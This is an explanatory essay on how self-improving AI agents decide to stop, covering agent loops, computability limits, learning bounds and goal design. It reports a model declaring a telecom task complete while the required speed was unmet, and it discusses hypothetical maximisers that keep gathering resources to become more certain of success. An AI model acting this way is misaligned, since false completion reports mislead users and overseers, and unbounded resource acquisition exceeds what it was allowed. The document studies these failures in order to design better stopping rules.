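# Stopping and completion criteria for self-improving AI agents

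## What it means for an agent to stop, finish and improve itself

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model outputs an instruction, such as to run a command or edit a file. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next instruction. This cycle has no built-in end, so every agent needs a stopping rule. A self-improving agent also changes parts of itself, so its designer must decide which changes to adopt and when to stop making them.

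Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a short example run. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first turn, the model outputs a request to run the project's tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the code file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, its reply contains no request for action, only a statement that it has fixed the bug. The surrounding program treats a reply without such a request as the end of the run.

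At each turn of such a loop, an agent must decide which action to take next and whether it has already done enough (*When May an Agent Stop?*, 2026). In the run above, a single reply settles both, because the loop continues only if the reply includes a request for another action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same rule in OpenAI's coding agent. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the command-line version of Copilot, states that the program around the model is purely mechanical and that the model decides when to stop.

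### Stopping and completion

*Stopping* means that the loop ends, for whatever reason. *Completion* means that the work meets the task's requirements, whether or not anyone has noticed. In the test-fixing run, the work was complete as soon as the edit was right, the second test run gave evidence of this, and the loop ended one turn later. A loop can also stop before the work is complete. Bolin points out that a Codex turn may end with a follow-up question to the user, at which point the task may be far from done.

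Crossing the two gives four combinations, here with the test-fixing run as the example:

| | Requirement met | Requirement not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop has ended** | The tests pass and the model signs off | The model signs off while a test still fails, or a cap cuts the run short |
| **Loop still running** | The tests pass and the model keeps editing | The model is still reading the code |

The top right cell covers two cases. If the agent declares the task done when it is not, that is a *false completion*. If a cap on turns ends the run, the work is also unfinished, but the agent has not claimed otherwise. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have ended its example before the edit, and the program would have reported an error and no final answer. A user who sees that error knows to look again, but a false completion gives no such warning.

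*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports a real case in which a model was working on a simulated telecom fault. The task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The model measured 27.5 Mbps, then called the function that signals completion, and the run stopped.

Every successful run passes through the bottom left cell, at least briefly, between the last useful edit and the sign-off. This becomes a failure, a *missed completion*, when the agent doesn't recognise that the task is done and carries on. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it as "Termination Miss" among ten ways in which agents fail, alongside "Premature Termination" for runs that stop too soon. Missed completion mostly wastes money, but an agent that keeps editing working code can also break it.

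Newer models may be more prone to failing to recognize that a task is finished. Wang and colleagues required models to end each message to a simulated customer with a tag naming the stage the task had reached. When the scoring ignored some stray formatting around the tags, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right stage in 100% of mid-task checks but in only 48.1% of checks after completion. All its wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage. The wording may explain some of these errors, because some tasks ended in a hand-off to a human, and a model could reasonably read "completed" as "the customer's problem is solved". A wrong tag also doesn't by itself waste an action. However, the same paper cites thirteen agent frameworks in which signals from the model help decide whether to continue or stop, and a wrong report can cause those frameworks to make the wrong choice.

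GitHub's Copilot signals stopping and finishing separately. It always emits one event when the loop ends, and it emits a second, optional event when the model judges the overall task fulfilled. In unattended operation, if the loop ends without the second event, the program reminds the model that it has not marked the task complete and restarts the loop. This protects against stopping early, but it also restarts runs that had finished and only failed to send the second event. Neither event establishes that the task is complete, because the second records only the model's judgment; that requires checking the work itself. Here, a *completion check* means a procedure that always ends and returns "done" or "continue".

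### Three things that can be over

Fixing the tests is a *task with a stated requirement*. The work either meets the requirement or does not, and the task is finished once it does.

A *search for the best answer* has no such condition. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the basic form of "autoresearch", in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program by proposing a modification, running a full training job, and keeping the change if the measured result improves. No training result can show that the search is complete, because a better modification may exist even after a run of failures. People usually end such searches when they judge that further trials are no longer worth the resources. They can also turn the search into a task by setting a score that is good enough.

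A *series of self-changes* is like a search for a better version of the agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, and each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next step edits. The present version is the *incumbent* and a proposed replacement is a *candidate*. Unlike in an ordinary search, an accepted change can alter how later changes are made, so a bad acceptance can damage more than one result. A series can also stop producing gains by itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines a program that speeds up other programs being applied to its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The designer can then conclude that this method has run out of gains, though a different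 method might still find some.

### What self-improvement covers today

Present self-improving agents mostly do something narrower than redesign themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by what changes. Some systems update the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Others leave the model alone and change the scaffold around it, which includes the prompts, stored memory, tools and control code. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable.

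In either case, the usual pattern is to propose a change, test it, and adopt it if it passes. The *gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the proposed change. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent, a model proposes one limited edit at a time and a fixed kernel tests the result. Any edit to the kernel's own files fails automatically. *AskALCF* (2026), which answers support questions from supercomputer users, changes its diagnostic rules and instructions in response to experts' corrections. Human reviewers make the final decision on every change that reaches users.

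A program outside the agent usually runs the loop that changes it. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) surveyed earlier systems and found that they relied predominantly on "fixed, human-designed loops". For example, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses its own goals and writes its own library of skills, but the procedure by which it acquires a skill never changes. More recent "hyperagents" can edit even the procedure that generates their modifications. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments with them still used a fixed set of tasks, a fixed evaluation and a fixed rule for choosing which version to build on. A designer can therefore usually put the rule that ends the series of changes in code that the agent does not rewrite.

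An agent may improve by finding the same answers faster or by becoming able to find answers it couldn't reach before, and a rising benchmark score does not distinguish the two. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates them in a small experiment on repairing logic programs, with no language model involved. A search that tried candidates blindly needed 1,094 checks on average to find a correct program, while one that recorded and used the reasons earlier candidates had failed needed about 10. Both could reach the same 2,187 targets. New targets became reachable only after a change in which parts of the program the search was allowed to edit.

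### What programs can settle about programs

The theory of computation sets limits on stopping, finishing and self-improvement, but people often overstate them. A *program* is a finite text of instructions. Given an input, it either ends after finitely many steps or runs forever. Since a program is a text, another program can take it as input, as happens whenever a coding agent tests a file. A *procedure that always ends* is a program that ends on every input.

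The *halting problem* is to find a procedure that always ends and correctly determines whether any given program halts on any given input. No such procedure exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose there were such a procedure, *H*. We could then build a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p* and uses *H* to determine whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. *D* loops forever if *H* outputs yes and halts if *H* outputs no. Now run *D* on its own text. If *D* halts, then *H* must have output yes, but that output makes *D* loop forever. If *D* loops forever, then *H* must have output no, but that output makes *D* halt. Both cases are contradictory, so *H* cannot exist.

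Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this from halting to input-output behaviour in general. If some programs have a given property of that behaviour and others lack it, no procedure that always ends can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. No such procedure can decide whether a program sorts every list correctly, for example, but one can decide whether it passes three particular tests within ten seconds each, by running the tests and timing them. The coding agent's check is of this second kind, so it can always finish, but passing it does not show that the program is correct on every input.

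Three terms sort yes-or-no questions by how far a procedure can go with them.

- A question is *decidable* if some procedure always ends with the right yes or no. Whether a program halts within a thousand steps is decidable: run it for a thousand steps.
- A question is *semi-decidable* if some procedure ends with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. Halting is the standard example. Run the program, and answer yes if it halts. If it has not halted yet, there is nothing to report.
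- A question is *limit-computable* if some procedure keeps revising its answer and is eventually right for good, without any signal that the last revision has happened.

Halting is also limit-computable, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) uses it to show that limit-computability can be of little use to someone waiting for an answer. A procedure can start with the guess "does not halt", run the program one step at a time, and switch to "halts" if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program, but a current guess of "does not halt" is never proof that the guess won't change. No additional procedure can finish for every program and identify a time when the guess is correct, because reading the guess at that time would decide the halting problem.

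The same thing can happen in a search for the best answer, such as the shortest program that prints a given text. A searcher can start with a program known to print the text, run all the shorter programs side by side, and keep the shortest one that has worked so far. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so at some point the searcher finds the shortest one that works and never replaces it. No general method can determine when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the text.

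An agent cannot escape these limits by rewriting itself. Lu argues that an ordinary program can simulate the whole process by treating the agent's current code, including the code that makes the changes, as data that changes from step to step. The halting proof therefore applies to a self-revising agent as it does to any other program. This result does not limit how much useful progress an agent can make. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers to a solvable problem, and so keeps getting faster on a growing range of inputs without ever solving a new kind of problem.

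The halting problem rules out a single procedure that can correctly tell, for *every* program, whether it halts. People can still prove that a particular program halts, and programmers do this all the time. For example, a loop that works through a list of forty files and never adds to the list must end, because the number of files left falls by one on each pass. A designer who controls how a program is written can require forms that make such a proof easy.

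Anyone can also cut a program off. Lu treats a language-model service this way, giving each query a step allowance calculated in advance. The service returns a failure mark if it has no answer within that allowance, so it always ends. A *hard limit* does the same for a whole run. It is a cap on steps, time or money, enforced by something other than the agent's own judgement. The cap ensures that the run ends, but the agent may not have completed its task or produced an answer by then.

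The designer of a stopping rule must first decide whether any procedure can recognise success in the case at hand, because that determines what the rest of the rule can achieve. The designer then words the goal and chooses a test for claims that the work has met it. If the task is to find the best answer rather than to meet a requirement, the designer has to decide when more searching is no longer worthwhile. An agent that changes itself needs a gate for those changes, a standard of evidence for passing it, and a point at which the series of changes ends. It also needs a way to hand a task to a later version without each version leaving the work to the next. Last, the designer sets outer limits that have to hold even if every earlier decision was wrong.

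## Finding out whether success can be recognised

A stopping rule can react only to what some procedure can detect. The designer therefore starts by asking whether a procedure that checks the work will eventually confirm success if the work succeeds, and whether it will eventually report failure if the work fails. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy called a problem well defined if a test exists that confirms any correct solution in finitely many steps. For wrong solutions, he allowed one version in which the test must also end and another in which it may run forever. In the second version, a stopping rule that relies on the test can detect success but may never detect failure.

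### A test suite, a proof and a shortest program

"Make these forty tests pass, with ten seconds allowed for each" is a decidable goal, because a checker finishes within 400 seconds. Without the time limit, the goal is semi-decidable. The checker would still output yes for code that passes, but it would run forever on code with an endless loop.

A decidable check doesn't mean that the agent's work will end. Two of the forty tests might contradict each other, so that no version of the code can pass both. Every attempt then clearly fails, and the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out.

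Proof search is semi-decidable. Suppose an agent has to prove a statement from a fixed list of axioms. A proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line, so the agent can go through all texts in order of length and stop at the first valid proof. This search finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever. While it is running, the agent can't tell from the search whether there is a long proof or none. The agent can also search for a proof of the opposite statement at the same time, which helps whenever one of the two has a proof. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. On those statements both searches run forever. So the agent can recognise a valid proof, but it has no sign that it should give up.

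The shortest program that prints a given text is limit-computable. The side-by-side search described in the previous section may find this program within the first hour, but to confirm that it is the shortest, the searcher would have to show that every shorter program prints something else or never halts.

No procedure can do that for every text. Suppose one could always find the length of the shortest program for a text. Then someone could write a program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million characters. That program would need only the supposed procedure, a loop and the number one million, which might come to a few thousand characters. (If the procedure itself is longer than a million characters, a larger number gives the same result.) The program would therefore print a text that no program that short can print, which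 is a contradiction. For a particular text, the searcher can still confirm that a program is the shortest if every shorter program has halted without printing the text.

### Why Levin's universal search can stop

Some searches through all possible programs do end. Leonid Levin found an algorithm that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. A search problem is one in which a proposed answer is easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The algorithm, now called *Levin search*, runs all programs in parallel and checks their outputs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how it halts once it has produced and verified the first correct answer.

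There are infinitely many programs and some never halt, so the search has to ration time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives a rule that works in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits runs for at most 2^(i − l) steps, where l is its length in bits, including the steps needed to check its output. In phase 3, for example, a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program two steps and a three-bit program one step. In phase 4, each of these allowances doubles. A program in an endless loop is stopped when its allowance runs out, so it cannot block the others.

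Suppose a 20-bit program would find the answer, and have it checked, in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 30, when it is allowed 2^10, or 1,024, steps. Under the usual coding, in which no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 2^31 steps, or about 2.1 billion, compared with 1,000 for someone who already knew which program to run. Theorists call the factor between the two constant because it depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. *Algorithmic Information Theory* says that these constants make the method inapplicable in this form, and credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which, among other tricks, reuse subroutines from earlier and simpler problems.

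Levin search stops when a candidate passes a check. If the goal is the shortest program that prints a text, a quick check can confirm that a candidate prints the text but not that it is the shortest, so the search would stop at the first working program it reached. The same difficulty arises when a program must be right on every input. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that Levin search cannot be applied directly there, because it would need a way to decide whether a candidate solves the problem or computes something else. A coding agent that tries versions of a program against a test suite can stop when one passes, but that program may still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover.

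### Learners that settle without being able to announce it

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a model of language learning that distinguishes being right from being able to stop. A learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time and states a hypothesis about the language after each one. Gold counted the language as *identified in the limit* if the learner eventually reaches a correct hypothesis and never changes it.

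Suppose the language is a finite set of sentences, each of which eventually appears in the stream, possibly many times. The learner can always guess that the language consists of exactly the sentences seen so far. Once the last new sentence has appeared, this guess is right and stays right. But the learner cannot tell when that has happened, because a long run of repeats could still be followed by a new sentence.

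Gold also considered learners that must stop and announce a final answer. No such learner can succeed on all finite sets, because whenever it stops, the true set might contain a sentence that has not yet appeared. But if the learner knows from the start that the set has exactly five sentences, it can announce its answer once it has seen five distinct ones. Knowing only that the set has at most five is less useful, because if it has four, the learner will wait forever for a fifth.

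Hilary Putnam's "trial-and-error predicates", from 1965, apply the same idea to yes-or-no questions. A machine may change its answer finitely many times, and the last one counts. The questions that can be answered this way are exactly the limit-computable ones. Lu extends the earlier argument about halting to all of them. If a procedure always ended and picked out a moment at which the machine's current answer was right, it would decide the question. Therefore, only decidable questions allow a guarantee that the machine will both reach the right answer and announce when it has.

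Designers often have an agent stop when its score has not changed for several rounds. Lu notes that such a rule is itself an ordinary program, so it can't be right for every process that eventually settles. It may still be reliable for a narrower family of processes, but somebody has to show that the process in question belongs to that family.

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction in defining successful teaching. Teaching is complete when the learner has both acquired the target concept and identified it, which means assigning probability 1 to it being the intended concept. A learner that has acquired the concept but still thinks another might be intended cannot stop asking yet, even though it already has what it needs.

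### Searches with no last improvement

In all the cases so far, a final answer exists whenever the search succeeds. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967, shows that some searches for a best program have no such answer. For some computable functions, every program can be replaced by another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the speed-up can be as large as one likes. For example, there are functions for which the second program takes about twenty steps wherever the first takes a million. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end, so a search for the fastest program never reaches a final answer.

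*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* adds that the sequence of ever faster programs is incomputable and that the programs grow in size. An agent therefore couldn't produce the improvements by following an algorithm. The paper avoids this problem by aiming for something less than the fastest program. It constructs a single program that, on large enough inputs, is at most about five times slower than the provably fastest one. This program also has a fixed delay, which *The New AI* notes may be huge.

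Blum constructed his functions to have no fastest program, so the theorem does not show that an everyday task such as sorting a list lacks one. The theorem also allows exceptions for finitely many inputs, so the speed-up may never appear if a program only receives inputs up to some fixed size. For such inputs, some program has the lowest worst-case running time, so a series of self-changes aimed at speed can have a last improvement, although the agent may be unable to recognise it.

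### How many trials show that a policy is good enough

Agents that learn by trial face a different limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment whose probabilities it does not know and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each situation. If the goal is "eventually reach the door", the agent can detect at once that it has arrived, but it may be unable to detect when its policy is good enough to stop learning.

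Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show the problem with an environment of three states: a start, a goal and a trap. On each try, the agent picks one of two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to the trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at the start. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. In either environment, an agent that always picks the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always picks the wrong action is certain to end in the trap. The agent can't tell the two environments apart until it has seen at least one move away from the start, so until then it can only guess which action is right.

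The chance of having seen such a move after N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. However large N is, this chance approaches zero as p does. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of tries, N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p), where δ is the failure rate that the designer will accept. For δ = 10%, the bound is 1,609 tries if p is 1/1,000 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so it cannot calculate the bound. Yang and colleagues also ran published learning algorithms on this environment with p between 1/10 and 1/1,000, and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-best policy rose as p fell.

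The result extends well beyond this one environment. A standard guarantee in the field, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is that the policy will with high probability be close to the best after a number of samples that the designer can calculate in advance. Yang and colleagues considered goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually" and "always". They proved that a goal in this language allows an efficient PAC guarantee in every environment if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met the goal. This condition holds for "reach the door within 100 steps" but not for "eventually reach the door", since a run that hasn't reached the door after any given number of steps might still reach it later.

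Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached a related result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for goals of the form "never enter a bad state", and state that a modified proof covers reaching a goal. Their argument shows that open-ended goals are sensitive to differences between environments that are too small to notice in any fixed number of trials. Suppose an action always keeps the agent safe in one environment but fails once in a million tries in a nearly identical one. An agent that repeats the action forever stays safe in the first environment but is certain to fail eventually in the second.

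Fixing the policy in advance doesn't help. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to verify from samples that a given policy reaches its goal with certainty. Its certificate assigns each state a number, similar to a distance from the goal, that must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step before the goal. The paper shows that, without further information, no number of samples set by the size of the problem is enough to learn such a certificate or to check a proposed one. In its example, the agent may land in a waiting state that it leaves with probability ε per step. If the chance of landing there is even, the permitted failure rate is 5% and ε is one in 10,000, a learner needs at least about 23,000 samples, and this number grows without limit as ε shrinks.

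### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A known lower limit on the probabilities removes the obstacle. If the designer knows that every possible move has a probability of at least 1/1,000, then an agent that has tried the unknown actions 5,000 times has less than a 1% chance of having seen neither exit in the three-state example. Akshay and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, a learner can obtain a correct certificate with high probability. In their experiments, certificates often held even when the condition they prove sufficient was not met. The learner still needs enough samples, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) shows that for some environments the number needed for each combination of state and action grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

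A limit on the time to the goal also works. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a known bound L on the expected number of steps a best strategy takes to reach the goal. Cutting every run off after 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers that strategy's chance of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. If L is 50 and ε is 0.1, the cutoff is 1,020 steps and the loss is at most five percentage points. The cutoff turns the open-ended goal into one with a deadline, to which the ordinary guarantees apply. Alur and colleagues mention a third possibility, in which the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

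A designer can also change the goal by discounting, which makes reaching it later worth less. PAC guarantees exist for discounted goals, but the best policy for the discounted goal may differ from the best policy for the original one. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99. A gamble with a 50% chance of reaching the goal on the next step and no chance afterwards is then worth about 0.50, while a route that is certain to reach it after 100 steps is worth only about 0.37, so an agent with a guarantee for the discounted goal would pick the gamble.

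Without any such assumption, an agent can still end up with the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works in stages. At each stage it halves its guess at the lowest probability in the environment, its tolerance for error and its permitted failure rate. Eventually the guess falls below the true value, and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. The permitted failure rates add up to a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies. The number of that stage appears only in the proof, because the agent lacks the facts about the environment needed to compute it. Gold's learner also eventually stops being wrong without being able to announce it.

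### When an agent can do without its teacher

Lu's theory addresses the same question for an agent that learns a rule from a *teacher*, which is any source that answers individual questions correctly. Each answer uses resources, so the agent should stop asking once it can answer every future question without help. Lu distinguishes between having the right rule and having grounds to remove the teacher.

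In Lu's small example, the inputs are whole numbers, and only their last three binary digits (the ones, twos and fours digits) matter. The unknown rule picks a subset of these digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so there are eight possible rules. The true rule picks the ones and twos digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the table compares the true rule with a rival that picks only the fours digit.

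| Query | Ones, twos, fours digits | True rule (ones and twos) | Rival (fours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The answer for 3 cuts the eight rules to four, and the answer for 5 cuts them to two. The answer for 6 eliminates neither of these, because under every rule of this kind it is 0 if the answers for 3 and 5 are the same and 1 if they differ. The agent has now passed three different tests and may by luck have chosen the true rule, but its record doesn't exclude the other remaining rule. Asking about 1 instead of 6 leaves only one rule after three questions, and the agent is then right on every whole number.

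The agent can draw this conclusion only because it already knows that just three digits matter and that the answers for 1, 2 and 4 determine all the others. Lu calls such knowledge a *completion specification*. Anyone who has a correct specification can apply it mechanically, but Lu proves that no procedure can produce one for every set of candidate rules when the rules are given as arbitrary programs, even if each program always halts.

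Two candidates are enough for the proof. Let the first always output 0, and let the second output 1 on input t if some program P halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. A specification would have to list inputs on which the two candidates differ, if they differ anywhere. If P never halts, they are the same function and no such input exists. If P halts, the list must contain an input on which the second candidate outputs 1. Anyone with the list could find out whether P halts by running the second candidate on each listed input. The halting problem is undecidable, so no procedure can produce such a list for every P. The list can be computed if the designer can guarantee that no two candidates compute the same function, because a search for a difference between each pair is then certain to end.

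Lu also ran an experiment on rules of this type with 8, 12 and 16 digits. Most inputs came from a restricted part of the range and a small share from the full range. Three of the stopping rules are relevant here. The *statistical rule* froze the current solution, tested it on 252 fresh examples, and removed the teacher if there were no errors. It allowed up to eight attempts and had a target error rate of at most 2%. *Certification on the stream* removed the teacher once the examples that happened to arrive had excluded every rival. The *supplied basis* used the completion specification to ask the most informative questions directly. The table gives the share of tasks in which each rule removed the teacher, with 600 tasks per row.

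| Inputs from the full range | Statistical rule | Certification on the stream | Supplied basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88.00% | 76.00% | 100% |
| 1% | 90.67% | 4.83% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the informative examples were so rare that the stream almost never delivered enough of them before the agent reached its cap. The statistical rule removed the teacher anyway, which was correct by its own standard of a 2% error rate. A solution that is correct on the common inputs but has the wrong rule errs on half of the remaining 1%, so its error rate is only 0.5%, but the agent is still wrong on a great many inputs. With the supplied basis, the agent needed 12 answers from the teacher on average, against about 953 with the statistical rule, most of which were used for testing.

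The experiment also tested a version of "stop when nothing changes", which removed the teacher once the solution's predictions on 128 unlabelled inputs had stayed the same at two checks in a row. When 10% of inputs came from the full range, this rule removed the teacher while the error rate was above the target in 32.17% of tasks, compared with 0.67% when 1% did. The results differ because missing the rare cases adds about 5 percentage points to the error rate when they make up a tenth of the inputs, but only 0.5 when they make up a hundredth. A designer who uses this kind of rule therefore needs some idea of how common the unseen cases are, which a stable score doesn't provide. These were small synthetic problems with exact answers and no language model, so the percentages do not carry over to deployed agents.

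### Can an agent succeed without recognising it?

An agent can succeed even when no general procedure can confirm that it has. For example, a searcher may have found the shortest program, or a learner may have found the right rule or the best policy. If the goal has a check that always finishes, an agent that runs the check on its work will recognise success. An agent can still miss success by failing to run the check, but the agent is then at fault rather than limited by what can be computed.

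The limits from computability disappear in principle when the machine is finite and the task is bounded. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a program that runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input has repeated a state and will loop forever. Likewise, "the shortest program that prints this text within a million steps" is a decidable goal, because a checker can run every shorter program for a million steps. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory may pass through 2^100 states before it repeats one, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

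The limit on learning by trial also applies to finite machines. Yang and colleagues' environment has only three states, and a larger or faster computer would not let the agent observe a move that has not yet happened. A deadline in the goal or a known lower bound on the probabilities would remove the limit. The designer has to supply one of them because the agent cannot get either from its own trials.

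## Writing a goal that gives the agent a reason to stop

An agent that can recognise success may still have no reason to stop, depending on how its goal ranks stopping against carrying on. The clearest case is an *expected-utility maximiser*, an idealised agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Such an agent can keep working forever on even a small task with an obvious end.

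### One more check

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips, in a passage John Danaher quotes in a discussion for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would never be completely certain it had reached a million, because the evidence from its senses is imperfect. It would therefore keep making paperclips to reduce the remaining doubt, and might build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, shows that a smaller target doesn't help. Even after an agent has apparently made the ten paperclips it was meant to make, becoming surer of the ten is still worth more to it than doing nothing.

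A task that people would call limited becomes open-ended when an agent maximises its probability of success. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, the broom's goal is bounded, since it earns nothing extra for extra buckets. But if the broom has resources to spare and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use those resources to become more certain. It might pour more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

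For example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent's credence (its own estimate of the probability) that the task is done is 0.99. Suppose also that each check finds and repairs nine tenths of any remaining faults.

| Checks made | Expected chance that the task is done | Gain from the last check | Value if each check costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
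| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 |

If checks carry no penalty, every further check gains something and the agent never stops. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent stops after one, because the second would gain less than 0.001. Checking helps only if the agent can also add water to the cauldron. An agent that can only look gains nothing, because its credence that the cauldron is full is, on average, the same after a look as before.

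Even a very small penalty per check ends the checking quickly. Cutting the penalty to one millionth, or raising the value of success to 1,000, extends the run to only four checks. The choice of what to penalize matters more. Under a fixed penalty per check, Bostrom's huge computer counts as one check. If it removes practically all doubt, it gains 0.01 for a penalty of 0.001, which is a better result than the single ordinary check gives. A designer therefore has to penalize the use of resources such as energy, money and computing time, and the agent can still use any resource missing from the list without penalty. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, both of which make a large investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

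### A payoff that grows with waiting

A different problem arises when the reward for finishing grows over time. Imagine a button that the agent can press once and that pays t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 10 pays 10, but pressing at step 11 pays 11, and the same holds for every later pair of steps. There is no best time to press. An agent that compares pressing now with what it could get by waiting will wait at every step, so it never presses and gets nothing. The broom at least has a full cauldron while it keeps checking. (An agent can also postpone a press without any growing payoff, if each version of it trusts the next one to press.)

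A deadline gives the agent a best time to press the button. If the button stops working after step 100, the agent should press it at step 100. Discounting can also work. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99, pressing at step t is worth t × 0.99^t, which peaks at about 36.6 at steps 99 and 100 and then falls. But discounting fails if the payoff keeps growing faster than the discount shrinks it. If the payoff doubles at every step, each wait multiplies the discounted value by 1.98, so there is again no best time to press.

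An agent can still have a reason to keep waiting when its payoff is bounded. If pressing a button at step t yields 1 − (1/2)^t, the payoff never exceeds 1, but waiting another step always increases it. The designer can set a time to press with little loss, because pressing at step 10 yields over 99.9% of the limit. If the payoff instead stops growing at step 100, pressing at any step from then on is equally good. The agent then needs a small penalty per step, or a rule that breaks ties in favour of pressing, to give it a reason to press rather than wait.

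Growing payoffs can also ruin an agent even if its run ends. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and may flip a coin any number of times. Heads triples its holding, and tails ends the game and leaves it with nothing. Each flip multiplies the expected holding by 1.5, so an agent that maximises its expected holding always flips again. After ten flips the expected holding is about 58, but the agent has nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. A series of changes an agent makes to itself can carry the same risk if each change might bring a large gain or break the agent beyond repair, and the designer scores only the average outcome.

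### Stopping at good enough

Pressing the growing button at any time is worse than pressing it at some later time, so an agent that presses it at all must settle for less than the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the general idea in the 1950s and called it *satisficing*. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) states it as a rule for a learning agent: the agent explores until some action's value exceeds a set aspiration level, then stops searching and keeps choosing that action. A coding agent aiming to load a page in 200 milliseconds might try versions that take 340, 260 and 180 milliseconds. It would stop at the third without finding out whether 120 was possible.

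When the outcome is uncertain, the designer has to specify what "good enough" applies to. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrated this with a target of nine paperclips. If nine *expected* paperclips are enough, the agent can accept a plan with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, but the plan will almost certainly produce none. If the designer caps the payoff, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, that gamble is nearly worthless. But an agent with a capped payoff still maximises the probability of getting its nine paperclips, so, like the broom, it has a reason to keep checking.

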